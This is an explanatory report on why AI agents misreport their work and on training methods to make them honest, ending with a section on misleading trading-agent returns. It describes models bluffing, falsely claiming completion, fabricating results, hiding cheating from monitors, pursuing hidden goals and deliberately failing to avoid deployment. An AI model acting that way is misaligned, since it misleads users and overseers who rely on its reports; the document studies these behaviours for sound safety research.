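A high reward for admitting failure creates the opposite risk. If an honest attempt at a solvable task brings a net reward of 0.7 (1 minus 0.3 for the effort) and an admission brings 0.75, the agent gains by reporting that the task can't be done. If the developer checks 20% of failure reports and gives no reward for those it finds false, a false report brings an average of only 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, less than the honest attempt, while a true one still brings 0.75.

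| What the agent does | Solvable task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.70 | 0 |
| Falsely claims success, no fine | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Falsely claims success, fine of 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Reports that the task can't be done | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Without a penalty, an agent gets the same reward for faking a solvable task as for doing it. With a penalty of 0.5 for faking, honesty gets the highest reward in both columns.

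That works only if the agent knows which kind of task it has. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the task is impossible. Honest work then earns 0.49 on average, reporting failure at once earns 0.645, and a false claim of success earns 0.70 without the fine or 0.55 with it. The false claim therefore earns the most unless there is a fine, in which case the agent does best by giving up on a task that is probably solvable.

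Checking every failure report and raising the fine to 1 would make honest work the best choice again. But to check a failure report, someone has to find out whether the task was possible, which may be as hard as doing it. The calculation also assumes that the agent chooses its report at the outset, whereas a real agent can try the task before deciding what to report. Agents may currently give up too rarely. Hochberg cites OpenAI's statement that its agents rarely "gave up", even on tasks that appeared impossible.

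### When bluffing pays better than trying

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar comparison by training models on both sides of a predicted threshold. In its coding task, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program checks it. The answer "correct" needs no support and is rewarded without a check. This imitates a real limitation, since tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

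On a buggy program, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns some amount *b*. An honest attempt earns *r*, but only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability *p*. The attempt earns *pr* on average, so honesty should survive training if

*pr*/*b* > 1.

One of the code models produced a valid counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts before training. For that model, the reward for a valid counterexample has to be at least 1.36 times the reward for a bluff.

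The threshold follows from the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. In any group that contains both bluffs and attempts, the expected update reinforces whichever has the higher average reward.

The researchers tested seven conditions: two code models, four versions of a logic puzzle about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, and a set of grade-school maths problems. They counted a run as collapsed if, by the end, the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the items where it could bluff. No run above the threshold collapsed, and runs well below it usually did.

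Some runs just below the threshold recovered. On one puzzle, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, all four models first drifted toward bluffing and then returned to between 68% and 85% honesty. They recovered because *p* isn't fixed. A checker rewards only valid attempts, so the model gets better at making them, and honesty can start to earn more reward than bluffing before bluffing has crowded it out, which is the race the title refers to.

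To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate. The average reward was the same at first, but the model could not raise it by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest and two ended in between. Checking helped because it taught the model the skill it needed to get more reward from honest verdicts.

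The simple threshold leaves out what the model learns from programs that really are correct. There, training rightly reinforces the answer "correct", and some of that push carries over to the buggy programs. The fuller condition for a training step to increase honesty is

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*,

where *κ* is the strength of this carry-over and *p̃* is the success rate weighted toward items on which the model still gives both verdicts. *κ* starts large and shrinks as the model settles on the correct programs. That is why runs slightly above the simple threshold first become less honest, on code almost completely, before they recover.

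The carry-over also works in the other direction, so rewarding "buggy" too heavily makes models less accurate on correct programs. With *pr*/*b* at 3, the share of correct programs that one code model called correct fell from 80% to 45%, and the other model's share fell from 74% to 52%. At a ratio of 2, both models were about as accurate on correct programs after training as before.

In the maths problems, the safe answer was "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times the reward for a right one, saying "I don't know" gets a higher reward on average. In two runs with a much harsher penalty, the model ended up answering at most 20% of the problems, much like the agent that gives up on solvable tasks.

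Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether the collapsed models had lost the ability to tell true from false. They fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, before training on one of the puzzles. The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle in all ten collapsed models they tested. These models still represented the right answer but no longer gave it, which supports describing their behavior as "bluffing".

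The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 200 steps. Each code experiment was run once, and these experiments only place the threshold between 0.95 and 2.0. The usual version of GRPO, which also divides by the spread of rewards in a group, would shift the threshold. The models also gave single verdicts, whereas an agent writes a report after many steps. An unchecked "done" resembles an unchecked "correct", but whether the same threshold applies to long agent tasks is untested.

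### Penalties that favour hidden faults

Punishing the false reports that a monitor catches could backfire by encouraging agents to hide their cheating. In Hochberg's model, a penalty lowers the net reward for cheating that the monitor detects, but cheating that it misses keeps its full reward. Hidden cheating is therefore more rewarding than open cheating if the effort of hiding it is a smaller disadvantage to the agent than the penalty it avoids.

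In the model, a penalty can restore honest work when the agent is confident that it can do the task. But when it isn't confident, honest work is likely to earn nothing, and hidden cheating can become its main strategy. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, so the developer may conclude that the penalty worked.

Developers can avoid this problem by removing the reward for all cheating, detected or not, for example by repairing the test that the agent exploited. If some cheating still earns a reward, training can draw the agent away from it by rewarding honest reports of failure more than hidden cheating is rewarded.

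The timing of the reward for honest failure reports may matter too. Hochberg simulated one network trained on both solvable and impossible tasks. When the reward started at the same time as the penalty, honest reports often had not replaced hidden cheating by the end of training. Rewarding honest reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs. One likely reason is that the network learns not to report failure on solvable tasks, and this habit carries over to impossible ones.

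According to Hochberg, OpenAI addresses this risk by leaving the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training run, so that models don't learn to evade the monitors. It is also expanding its graders to reward models that correctly identify a broken task.

Hochberg's results hold exactly within his model, but nobody has tested whether they apply to language-model training. He lists nine published experiments that broadly fit his model. In one, developers penalized a reasoning model whenever a monitor caught it cheating, and after long training it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. None of the nine experiments measured the detection rates and costs required to apply Hochberg's model.

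A penalty can favour concealment, but it doesn't always do so. Hochberg's own reanalysis of published training data also shows penalties coinciding with better behaviour. The models earned reward for passing a visible coding test, and in runs with a penalty they lost some of it if a probe found signs of deception. The share of solutions passing the visible test exceeded the share passing all tests by more than 30 percentage points in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the strongest penalty.

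### Did these incentives cause the measured overclaiming?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that poor graders and easy training tasks may explain their results, but they say testing whether training pressure causes overclaiming was beyond the scope of their study. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, vary only what the grader sees and rewards, and compare the copies' work reports. People outside the labs can't run that test on a frontier model because they don't control its training.

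OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions, yet the later GPT‑5.6 models still misled readers in most of their incomplete file reviews. Smyth's team concludes that models are under pressure to appear finished throughout training, and that a narrow correction is unlikely to remove that pressure. Another possible explanation is that the remedy worked on impossible tasks but did not carry over to long, feasible ones.

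Some false reports may have a different cause. The o3 explanation about discarded reasoning doesn't fit the file reviews well, because Smyth and colleagues compared each report with tool output that the agent had already received. They also gave a model a single flawed proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the flawed step in its correct form, apparently without noticing the change. It also said that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one that had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. A model could make that mistake without having been rewarded for overclaiming, although a grader that read only the report would not correct it.

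## Can agents be trained to report truthfully?

Several developers have tried rewarding honesty in training. OpenAI has rewarded models for admitting that they can't do a task, and has trained a model to write a confession after its answer. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on examples of honest admissions, or added an honest reviewer that they can switch on once the work is done.

Each method has made models more candid in at least one test. But most of the tests measured how a model answers direct questions about its conduct, whereas an agent's user usually just reads an unprompted message saying the work is complete.

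### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT‑5 Thinking, OpenAI's main reasoning model at the time. After the model answers, it receives a system message requesting a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every explicit or implicit instruction and objective the answer should have met, analyses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

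A separate reward model scores the confession on whether its list is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. That score affects only the confession, so a model that tricked the grader of its main answer keeps that reward and gets more for admitting the trick. The reward model doesn't need labels for what really happened, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks as well as to tasks they design to catch misbehaviour.

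In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11 words, and kept labelling sentences with the requested lengths. In its confession, it admitted that it had missed the word counts.

OpenAI tested the model on datasets that differed from its training tasks and were designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the results aren't rates for normal use. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations it hid was higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

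In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't expect a model that can fool the judge of its answer to fool the judge of its confession too. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. Even if a false confession would also fool its judge half the time, an honest one earns more if the judge accepts it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code where it cheated and the judge only has to check that line. This is the same kind of comparison as the bluffing threshold in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, but here the honest option is easy, though only if the model knows what it did wrong.

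OpenAI tested the argument on the word-count task by having the same weak judge, which was bad at counting, grade both the letters and the confessions. As training went on, the model got better at fooling the judge about its letters, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. Word counts are a favourable case, though, because they are much easier to check than a claim to have reviewed a codebase carefully.

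A small independent replication used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The researcher couldn't get the model to discover the labelling trick during training, so he or she instructed it in the prompt to write a word count after each sentence. The model's confessions became more honest over 100 training steps, while it met the length requirements in at most 10% of its answers throughout. But a word-counting program scored these confessions, so the replication doesn't retest OpenAI's more surprising finding that a weak judge is enough. When the researcher made models number every word in their reasoning, most of the false confessions disappeared, which suggests that the models had mostly failed to check.

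### Would asking have been enough?

A researcher at Anthropic, whose group works on similar methods, objected that a low rate of hidden violations doesn't show that the training achieved much, because the model might have confessed nearly as well if simply asked. OpenAI's control model, trained without the confession reward, already confessed fairly well when asked, and the model trained with the reward did only somewhat better. Nothing in the training tasks gave the model an obvious reason to lie in its confession, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. The improvement could have come from more thorough reports.

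OpenAI's researchers agreed that the untrained model confesses quite well and that blatant lies in confessions are rare. They found no deliberate omissions among the errors they examined from either the untrained or the trained model. They didn't think the trained model had merely learned to please its judge, because the tests used a different judge, which checked whether the confession mentioned a specific misdeed. They also pointed to the word-count experiment, where the model learned to cheat but confessed more.

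The critic replied that the word-count experiment needed its own control, with the same training but no reward for confessing. OpenAI's researchers expected that confessions would not improve without that reward. The critic thought they might, since a model that has learned a trick may also get better at recognizing it. The researchers had not run the control and didn't promise to.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, more confessions stated outright that the misbehaviour made the answer fail an objective, and fewer expressed uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment and so had a reason to fail on purpose. After training, the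 model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did so to stay under the limit.

A shift from "unsure" to a definite admission could come from greater honesty or from more careful checking, and these data don't show which. A customer who wants to know whether the work is finished benefits either way. The difference matters if a future agent has a reason to hide something, because thoroughness alone wouldn't make it confess. In the meantime, an operator can ask any capable model for this kind of report in one extra message, and the model needs no special training.

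The fixed format also limits what a confession can reveal. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A model's written reasoning, which has no set format, may reveal such problems. In many of their tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning. However, most of those tests measured whether a hint had influenced the answer, which isn't what confessions are for.

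### From small errors to hidden goals

To test whether training can make a lying model honest, researchers need a model that lies when asked. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) used GPT‑4.1, which reliably keeps a secret when instructed to.

Self-report fine-tuning trains a model on 770 short conversations based on 385 high-school-level questions. In each conversation, the assistant answers a question, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Every question appears once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The method uses no reward or judge. The model learns to imitate both of the assistant's turns, so it learns to give false answers as well as to admit them.

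The researchers then gave the model four long tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns. In each, the system prompt contained a hidden goal and told the model to keep that goal confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines flights, which were far more expensive. In another, it had to plan a day trip and secretly share the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

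They scored the answers with

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*),

where *R* is the share of hidden goals that the model admitted and *P* is the share of its admissions that were true. Before the training GPT‑4.1 never admitted a hidden goal, which gives a score of 0. Afterwards it scored 0.98, and it claimed a goal it didn't have in at most 1% of cases. Over several questions it also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of its goal, depending on the task, compared with none before.

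The model had to be trained on the false answers as well as the admissions. When it was trained only on the admissions, with the false answers left in the conversation as context, it no longer revealed any details on any task. This is probably because GPT‑4.1 already answered 99% of these simple questions about its own errors correctly, so the admissions taught it nothing new. Training it on the false answers alone lowered that figure to 72%, where guessing would give 50%, which gave the training on admissions something to correct. This supports the objection to confessions, since it suggests that honesty training works mainly when the model would otherwise be dishonest.

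Li and colleagues also used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. The effect mostly disappeared when they trained the model to call its answers false, as the answer key did, but much of it returned when they trained the model to report what it believed, even when that was wrong. So the method appears to teach a model to disclose its beliefs, which doesn't help with errors the model hasn't noticed.

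These results also don't transfer easily to work reports. The model pursued its hidden goals as often as before, and it admitted to the instruction it had received, whether or not it had carried it out. An operator mainly needs to know what the agent did. As a side effect, the training made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with a user's request (61% of the time, down from 72%). Since the order to keep the secret was in the system prompt, some of the new openness may come from this change, although the researchers doubt that it is the main cause.

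### Training for honesty in general

Teaching a model to report on itself may be less effective than teaching it to be honest overall. Anthropic's *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* compares several techniques in five settings where models say things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, compared with 52% for fine-tuning on self-reports.

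The Anthropic group also tried training the model to tell only the truth inside a separate, specially marked block. None of the versions they tried did better than general honesty training, and the model told the same lies inside the block as outside it. This is some evidence against the hope behind confessions, that a separate output can avoid the pressures on the main answer. However, OpenAI trained a frontier model by reinforcement learning, which may work better than the Anthropic group's methods.

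Even models trained to lie could often recognize their own lies when the researchers asked about them separately. They scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on the scale Advani used for his judges, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anthropic later tried to improve on this by fine-tuning open-weight models to answer the question "did you lie?". The researchers collected lies the models had told in 12 settings, trained on half of the types and tested on the rest. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for familiar types of lie but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 for new ones. Larger models without this training often did better. A developer using this method would therefore need examples of most of the ways its agents misreport their work.

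Another problem with experiments on models trained to lie is that the models may not be lying. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just be repeating the phrase. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Their criticism applies whether a method for eliciting the truth succeeds or fails, because the method can't draw out a belief that the model doesn't have. The researchers built 13 new models whose written reasoning shows what they believe.

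### A reviewer that can't affect the work

Confessions and self-report fine-tuning adjust the weights the model uses for its work, so either could change how well it does that work. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that software can switch on and off. The main model answers with the adapter off, so the adapter can't influence the answer. The software then switches the adapter on and inserts a prompt for a review.

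To train the adapter, the researchers needed reviews containing information that an outsider couldn't get from the response alone. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write tasks, each with two system prompts, a neutral one and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. Claude saw the model's responses to both prompts and knew which was which, so it could judge whether the prompt had changed the model's behaviour. It then wrote a review in the model's voice, ending in "pass" or "fail". After filtering, the researchers had 28,321 examples from six models, covering 11 kinds of misconduct.

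The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that earlier researchers had trained to exploit made-up quirks in its grader, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations, and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, it never admitted this when asked. With the adapter on, it flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a quirk and correctly passed 95.3% of the others, and its reviews often named the quirk. An ordinary Llama model that knew nothing about the quirks flagged 46.1% of the same exploiting responses, so nearly half could be detected from visible clues alone. Dietz's team trained each version once and reported the best of two to four review prompts, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

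The result most relevant to track records is that the reviewer was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model internally represents that it is flattering a user, but can make up a number without representing it as false. If that's right, a reviewer inside the model may miss some invented results for the same reason that the model produced them. Also, every training conversation was a single exchange, far shorter than an agent's run.

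### Paying for "I couldn't do it"

After o3, OpenAI changed what it rewarded in training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks that the model couldn't finish because, for example, it had no network access or the job was too large. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors. A third group lacked an essential input, such as an image that the user asked about.

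OpenAI then measured how often the model's answers were deceptive in similar situations.

| Test | o3 | GPT‑5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |

In the coding tasks, GPT‑5 Thinking was less deceptive than o3 for 10 of the 11 types of obstacle. These differences are large, but the tests closely resemble the training. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions from other researchers. GPT‑5 Thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. As with the missing-image results, this training is not the only difference between the two models.

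An impossible task usually gives the agent some sign that something is wrong, and that sign may greatly affect whether it reports truthfully. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents report a failure honestly when the tool explicitly reports it, and that most fabrication occurs when they have to infer the failure from an input that doesn't state it. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested did hide explicit errors, but they were older and many had to answer in a fixed format. An agent reviewing 200 files gets no error message for the ones it skips, and it could have reviewed them all. An agent that has learned to say "this can't be done" therefore hasn't necessarily learned to say "I stopped early".

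Results from OpenAI's later models fit this explanation but don't prove it. In tests reported in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI had GPT‑5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT‑5.6 models, write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations. Sol misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30% less often than GPT‑5.5 did in the same kind of simulation. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold and compared many behaviours without correcting for the number of comparisons, so chance could explain part of the difference.

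Results from longer tasks are worse. In OpenAI's internal use, Sol sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, though the company describes the rates as low. In one case, it updated a research draft with the deliberately false claim that it had computed and verified an equation. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that the script had inserted the expected value. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. Sol often downplayed or omitted its cheating in its summary for the user, while calling it cheating in its reasoning. These results, like Sol's record in the OverclaimBench file reviews, show that better reports in chat don't guarantee better reports from agents.

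Impossible tasks are also becoming less reliable as tests. OpenAI found that Sol reasoned about how it would be graded much more often in some tests, particularly impossible coding tasks, than in simulated everyday use. In some runs with impossible tasks or unreliable tools, Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose the problem, but its final message still presented unverified work as complete.

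### Honesty when nobody asks

Of these methods, only training on impossible tasks directly rewards honesty in the message that users normally read.

| Method | What it changes | When the model is meant to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| Confessions | The model's own weights, by rewarding a second output | When a system message asks for a report |
| Self-report fine-tuning | The model's own weights, by imitation of errors and admissions | When someone questions it |
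| General honesty fine-tuning | The model's own weights, by imitation of honest answers | In any answer |
| Split-personality training | A separate adapter | When software switches the reviewer on |
| Impossible tasks | The model's own weights, by rewarding the main answer | In the ordinary answer |

A model can answer questions honestly and still volunteer little. Sol's false equation is an example, since the truth came out only after a challenge. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes the same pattern more generally. Current models oversell their work and stop early, act embarrassed when someone objects, and then do it again. The paper also reports that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning usually had almost the same effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted what a model knew led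 to little dishonesty on unrelated subjects.

If models have no general disposition to deceive, they should often answer direct questions truthfully. But then there may be no single disposition to fix, and training that corrects one kind of false claim could leave others unchanged. Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because training models to admit wrong answers about school subjects carried over to revealing secrets. It is unknown whether it would also carry over to an agent reporting, without being asked, that it skipped 50 files.

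Operators can set the harness to request a confession at the end of every run and attach it to the work report, so that users don't have to ask for one. This would help most with failures the agent knows about. It would help less with many of the false claims that Yang and colleagues collected. In one of those sessions, two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but its code exited before creating the required indexes for tables that already had a certain type of key. A confession would reveal this bug only if writing it led the agent to reread the code. In OpenAI's results, too, nearly all the violations that the model failed to confess came from confusion about the instructions or from mistakes it hadn't noticed.

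Operators can also use the system prompt to suppress honesty. In the replication with Qwen3-8B, confessions stayed honest when the model was told in the system prompt that a reviewer liked confident answers or that failed answers would count against it. But when it was ordered to claim full compliance whatever the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures. A developer could train a model to refuse such orders, but the operator would still choose which model to use.

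None of the experiments with confessions, self-report fine-tuning or split-personality training measured whether agents' ordinary work reports became more accurate. Tests that could measure this now exist. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gives every model the same known failure, such as a browser timeout or a crashed test runner, and checks whether the final report claims anything the model didn't observe. Because the failure is fixed in advance, a model can't raise its score by doing the task better. The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues designed could be used to check reports on long jobs that an agent is able to finish. Running both tests on one model before and after honesty training would show whether the training improves the reports that users rely on.

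### From one run to two hundred

A confession covers a single answer, but an operator could collect one from every run and use them to estimate a success rate. Suppose the agent in the 200-task example writes a confession after each of its 150 finished runs, of which 120 were correct and 30 wrong. If it wrongly confesses to failure in 10% of the correct runs and misses the failure in 10% of the wrong ones, it reports success in 108 + 3 = 111 runs, or 74%, although the true figure for finished runs is 80%.

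The operator can correct for this. If *c* is the share of runs with a claim of success, *f* the rate of false confessions and *m* the rate of missed failures, the true success rate is

(*c* − *m*)/(1 − *f* − *m*) = (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 80%.

Someone has to estimate *f* and *m* by independently checking a sample of runs, and the rates have to be about the same for the remaining runs. Imperfect confessions are then still useful, because an agent that confesses with known error rates supports a better estimate than one that says "done" every time.

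But the formula can't recover the 60% that a buyer needs, because the agent abandoned 50 tasks without writing a confession. The harness could still prompt the agent for one if the agent ran out of time, but not if the harness itself crashed. Even when confessions are honest, an operator can publish only the best 40 runs.

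## How can accurate trading returns give a false picture of skill?

Anyone deciding whether to give a trading agent money wants to know what it will earn next. An accurate past return is a poor guide to that if it came from luck or from a market in which nearly everyone gained. Although the account balance shows what the agent earned, which makes a return seem harder to distort than a success rate, an operator can still choose which accounts to show, just as it can choose which runs to publish. Most of the known distortions come from the researchers and operators who design the tests and choose what to publish, and they can occur even when the agent reports everything accurately.

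Most published returns for trading agents come from backtests. Researchers replay past prices, let the agent decide at each step what to buy and sell, and calculate what it would have earned. They often summarize the result as a Sharpe ratio, the average return above a safe rate divided by how much the returns vary. A strategy that averages 8% a year while Treasury bills pay 3%, with a standard deviation of 10% in its yearly returns, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

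### Choosing the best of many versions

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but the ratio measured over a single year has a standard error of about 1, so about one in six such strategies will show a ratio above 1 by luck. Testing many versions and reporting the best one favors versions that got lucky.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) restates an approximation for its size, which the finance researchers Bailey and López de Prado published in 2014. If *N* independent strategies have no skill, the best of them should show a Sharpe ratio of about

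SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))].

Here *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(*x*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *x*. For 12 trials over one year, *V* is 1 and the two Φ⁻¹ values are 1.38 and 1.87. The expected best is then 0.423 × 1.38 + 0.577 × 1.87, or about 1.7. Over four years the standard error falls to 0.5, which halves the expected best for any number of trials.

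| Independent trials without skill | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year | Expected best, four years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio measures how confidently a result clears this threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s*·SR + (*k* − 1)·SR²/4)],

where *T* is the number of returns, both Sharpe ratios are per period, and *s* and *k* are the skewness and kurtosis of the returns, which correct for departures from a normal distribution. Gencay requires a value of at least 0.95. If the researcher named a single strategy in advance, there was no selection, and the threshold is zero.

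Gencay applied this to an agent that searches for strategies. GPT-4.1 composed 100 strategies from a menu of approved building blocks, and the software recorded all 102 trials on US stocks from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. It exceeded the search's threshold of 1.21 by 0.48. Over five years, that margin is about 0.48 × √5 = 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It earned 4.7% over the four years, while holding the stocks earned 40.8%.

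If an agent ran this search and reported only "a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69", the number would be correct, but the operator might never learn of the other 101 trials. A person who tests strategies by hand at least knows roughly how many they have tried.

Failing the test doesn't prove a strategy is worthless. Gencay repeated a shorter search five times. Each time the agent settled on the same family of strategies, and all five made between 26% and 33% in the later period, but none passed. Four years is too short to establish a moderate edge. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data for its expected result to be two standard errors above zero.

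A second statistic estimates the probability of backtest overfitting, which means choosing a strategy that fits chance patterns in past data. Gencay's version divides the history into 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to pick eight of them, it finds the best strategy on those eight blocks and ranks it on the other eight. The estimate is the share of splits in which the winner ranks no better than the median on the other eight blocks. In a search on exchange-traded funds, the estimate was 0.80, and the chosen strategy later lost 21%. In the 102-trial search it was only 0.01, although that winner also disappointed. It could stay near the top of the ranking while earning almost nothing because most of its competitors lost money.

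### Why reruns are not independent trials

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of published studies, gives an example in which four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions of an agent. Each version is run five times, for a total of 60 runs. A researcher who picks the version with the best average is choosing among 12 results, and one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60. The number of independent trials may differ from both, because every run traded the same market history.

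Suppose the Sharpe ratios of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8, because all the runs tend to do well or badly depending on how the year went. The best of 60 would then beat the group's average by about √0.2 × 2.3 = 1.0, so the table overstates the effect of selection. But averaging the runs hardly helps, because they all cover the same year in the market. The average of all 60 has a standard error of √(0.8 + 0.2/60) = 0.90, compared with 1 for a single run.

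The same problem arises within a single account. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two fleets of agents run by the authors' laboratory. Positions opened on the same day depend on the same market moves, and the authors found that counting each one as separate evidence had made their error margins about 2.5 times too narrow. They had to retract two claims that a particular group of agents was the only profitable one.

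Reruns show how much a result depends on randomness in the model's answers. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark, rta-bench-1, in which two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The average returns of the best and worst models in the 2026 test were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could not reliably rank them.

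Repeating trials doesn't correct for a choice that researchers made by looking at the results. Xu and colleagues report that the developers of FinMem, an early trading agent with a layered memory, chose the risk setting that had the highest return during the test period. The developers also ran five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice.

### Failed agents and missing stocks

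Survivorship bias can enter a backtest before the agent makes any decision. Researchers who test an agent on the past prices of today's largest companies have excluded the companies that collapsed and included the ones that grew. Wang measures this bias in the paper's own benchmark, a list of 56 large US stocks that a trader in January 2020 could not have predicted. Held in equal amounts, those stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%.

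Selecting stocks by their news coverage can have a similar effect. FinCon, a system of several cooperating agents, traded portfolios drawn only from stocks with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Xu and colleagues point out that this makes a stock's eligibility depend on coverage that hadn't yet appeared when the test period began, though nobody has estimated how much this changed the returns.

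Few researchers discuss the problem. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), by Kong, Lee and colleagues, reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 1.2% mentioned survivorship bias and 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, the use of information from after the decision.

Operators can drop agents from a track record as easily as researchers can drop stocks from a study. In the first of the two fleets that Barton and colleagues describe, users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and each account's agent traded for 21 days. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, but that is still more than 500 profitable accounts to show a prospective customer. Their past gains would probably have been a poor guide to future ones, since in the second fleet an agent's rank in one period had almost no relation to its rank in the next (a correlation of 0.018).

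Even a single agent's record can leave out its failures if it counts only closed positions. An agent that sells its winners and keeps its losers will show a high share of profitable trades, and the losses will appear only when someone values the positions it still holds.

### News and memories from after the decision

A US company often publishes its results a few minutes after the stock market closes at 16:00. Many backtests match news to prices by calendar date, so they pair a 16:05 headline with that day's closing price. The simulated strategy can then buy at a price set before the news was published.

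Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that bought a stock for one day after a headline about better-than-expected results or a raised outlook, and bet against it after the opposite news. When Wang matched headlines by date and traded at the closing price, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). When Wang used the true publication times and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. Most of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close, for which the measured return fell from a gain of 103.0 basis points per trade to a loss of 8.3.

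Early access to headlines inflates a backtest's returns only if the strategy can also trade at the price from before the news. In a separate test, Wang gave agents the evening's headlines too early but still filled their orders at the next opening price. These agents earned no more than agents with correctly timed news.

Statistical corrections don't catch this kind of mistake. Gencay demonstrated this with a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was about 35, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, a perfect score. It did even better on the held-out years, because they had the same leak. The deflated ratio corrects for luck in choosing among valid tests, but this strategy's returns came from the leak.

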